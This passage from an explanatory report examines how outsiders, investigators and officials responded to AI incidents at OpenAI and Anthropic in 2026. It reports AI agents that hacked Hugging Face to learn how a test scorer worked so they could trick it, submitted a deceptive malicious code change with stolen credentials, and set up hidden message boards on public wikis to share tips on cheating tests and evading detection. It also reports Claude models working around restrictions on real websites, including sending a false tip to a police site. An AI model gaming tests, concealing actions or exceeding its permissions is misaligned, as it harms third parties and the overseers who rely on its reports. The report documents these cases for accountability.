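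The public would have learned very little from a compulsory report in any case, because California keeps incident reports confidential and a developer can satisfy the law with the date and a short description of what happened. OpenAI's voluntary accounts were far more detailed, but the company could have stopped publishing them at any time.

### The terms of the August investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Two of them had publicly favoured far more openness: Cotra in the essay on total research transparency, and Greenblatt as a co-author of *AI 2040*. They accepted much narrower terms in order to see OpenAI's records:

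- They examined an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They answered seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
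- They did not judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of these terms. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their saying so.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and later invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They began with about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, some of which they already had. Readers of a published system card can also point out a gap, but they can rarely get the company to fill it within two weeks.

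The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far more text than three people could read. They therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part.

The AI readers missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of files. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch any AI reader lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if one had.

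Even so, the investigators corrected an important part of the early public accounts, which described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face's logs could show the agents' actions but not this motive. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, often after recognising that it went beyond their task.

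The restrictions drew criticism. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who argued that groups like METR must stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage.

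METR partly confirmed Krueger's worry. In a footnote, its staff wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The footnote is unusually direct evidence that reviewers who depend on a company's invitation feel pressure, even when they take no fee. METR had asked for more access before it began its review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that outside experts be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

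The report was also unlikely to change OpenAI's response, because the company published its own list of repairs the same day. The investigators may have influenced some of those repairs in private, since their work informed OpenAI's analysis. METR's later test of OpenAI's monitoring is a clearer case of outsiders causing a correction.

### The incident OpenAI did not announce

Nine days after these reports came out, Reuters revealed another incident, which two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had discovered after searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised AI activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German wiki for programmers. The agents had been exchanging tips there since May on how to cheat in tests and avoid detection. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

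In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter combined this evidence with interviews. The wiki's public logs pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses and showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. Four of them said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. According to Nolan, the company confirmed the incident only after the story appeared.

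The researchers could show that the activity had happened and who was probably behind it, but they needed people inside the company to establish how long its officials had known about it.

Both incidents involved unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents set up in the same few months. Hugging Face announced the July attack, and OpenAI came forward five days later. In the other incident, the wiki's operator spent hours deleting the agents' pages, and OpenAI said nothing in public until reporters wrote about it. The wiki incident was much less serious, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would have disclosed the July attack so quickly if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

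Other people soon extended the search. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups on 9 September. Many had searched elsewhere for odd strings of text or usernames from the German wiki. Everyone the reporters spoke to had found more than ten further sites, including a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts teacher. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Because many started from the same clues, an estimate of the total based on comparing their lists would probably be too low.

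The August investigation did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR mentioned in a footnote that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents had been making such message boards since at least May. Within two weeks, people with no access to OpenAI had documented part of that pattern from public web pages, which was possible only because the agents had left messages there. Such searches would not reveal an incident that stayed inside a company's systems.

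Some authorities had tried to learn about such incidents through official channels. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not tell journalists when it had arrived, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the EU's deadline. Euronews (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament called on the EU's AI Office to act after the researchers' findings came out, rather than after the confidential report.

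OpenAI responded to the Reuters story by promising a standard for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developer did not intend. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define one, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

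This is probably the clearest change that outside readers have caused. Volunteers found the fault, reporters and their sources made it hard to deny, and within two weeks OpenAI changed what it publishes. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides which incidents to report.

### What officials did with the public accounts

For their letter of 3 August, 15 state attorneys general took the scale of the attack from Hugging Face's timeline and learned about the missing safeguards from OpenAI's own post (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They learned about earlier warning signs, such as monitoring systems that had been disconnected, from the people who spoke to Reuters.

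The letter asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop similar hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely. The letter also repeated the mistaken account of the agents' motive, which the investigators had not yet corrected. Three weeks later, one of the signatories, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), announced a subpoena. Public accounts gave officials enough information to start, and officials could then use legal powers to demand what the accounts left out.

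California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The main allegation is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

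The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Neither accusation depends on whether SB 53 required an incident report.

OpenAI's own disclosures may help the state's case, since the company's account of the alerts in June and July bears directly on what it could have foreseen. But Bonta also had a subpoena, so the state may not have needed the published reports. The lawsuit could discourage other developers from disclosing as much, unless courts treat companies that hide such facts more harshly than those that publish them.

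Pressure for new legislation began with the first announcements. Casar called almost immediately for mandatory disclosure of security incidents (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had asked for more regulation by then. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, and on 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

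OpenAI had lobbied against that law the year before. It now wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the German wiki incident, because anyone could edit the pages and the agents took no secrets. Reuters's sources said OpenAI discovered the wiki incident in the weeks before 4 September, so the company may already have known about it when it made the request.

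Critics saw other motives in OpenAI's request for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who warned that the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. He also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. California has not yet changed the law, though the governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting.

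OpenAI also tightened its monitoring, isolated its tests more strictly, and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. The attack itself was the most direct cause of these changes, since OpenAI had discovered its own role through an internal alert and would have had reason to make them even in secret. Publicity presumably made the changes faster and larger. Officials' response depended more on Hugging Face and OpenAI's staff. The incident might not have become public without Hugging Face, and the attorneys general would have known much less about the warnings that preceded it if not for OpenAI's staff.

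### Complaints about safety frameworks and missing system cards

Outsiders have also checked what developers publish against what they promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The watchdog read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and OpenAI had not applied them.

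OpenAI disputed the accusation, Fortune reported that month. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work on their own for long periods. It did not think this model had that ability.

The watchdog found the discrepancy using only public documents. The framework contained the promise, and the system card gave the rating and the company's reasons for not applying the safeguards. The complaint could also lead to a sanction under SB 53, but a court would first have to decide what an ambiguous sentence required. Six months later, at the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

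Missing system cards are easier to detect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published a short one about three weeks later, after researchers and journalists noticed the omission. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a public commitment to transparency. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

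Google had published that card months before the protest and the letter, so they cannot have caused its publication. If outside pressure did, it came from the early critics. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic similarly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and xAI published one the following month. The criticism may have helped, although xAI could have been planning to publish the card anyway.

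Like the campaign over unreported drug trials, these complaints concerned an omission that was easy to spot and fix. They were less useful for improving the tests that the documents report. A developer can respond to a complaint about a late card by publishing one with little detail, and outsiders then have to argue about what it leaves out. Since SB 53 took effect, campaigners have at least been able to cite a legal duty as well as a promise.

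### Anthropic's report on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

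In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The police told reporters that taking two months to detect and report the tip was "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic found the fault in its own records and announced the main remedy in the same report, so outside readers did not prompt that change. Outsiders may have influenced the company earlier, because the investigations of OpenAI had shown what could happen to a company whose silence was discovered. That probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to search its records and publish the results. The police also complained about the delay, which Anthropic could address by detecting such actions sooner and warning the affected organisations promptly.

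Unlike Hugging Face, the police could not raise the alarm themselves. They received the false tip in July, but it was one of many messages on a site open to the public and ended up marked as spam.
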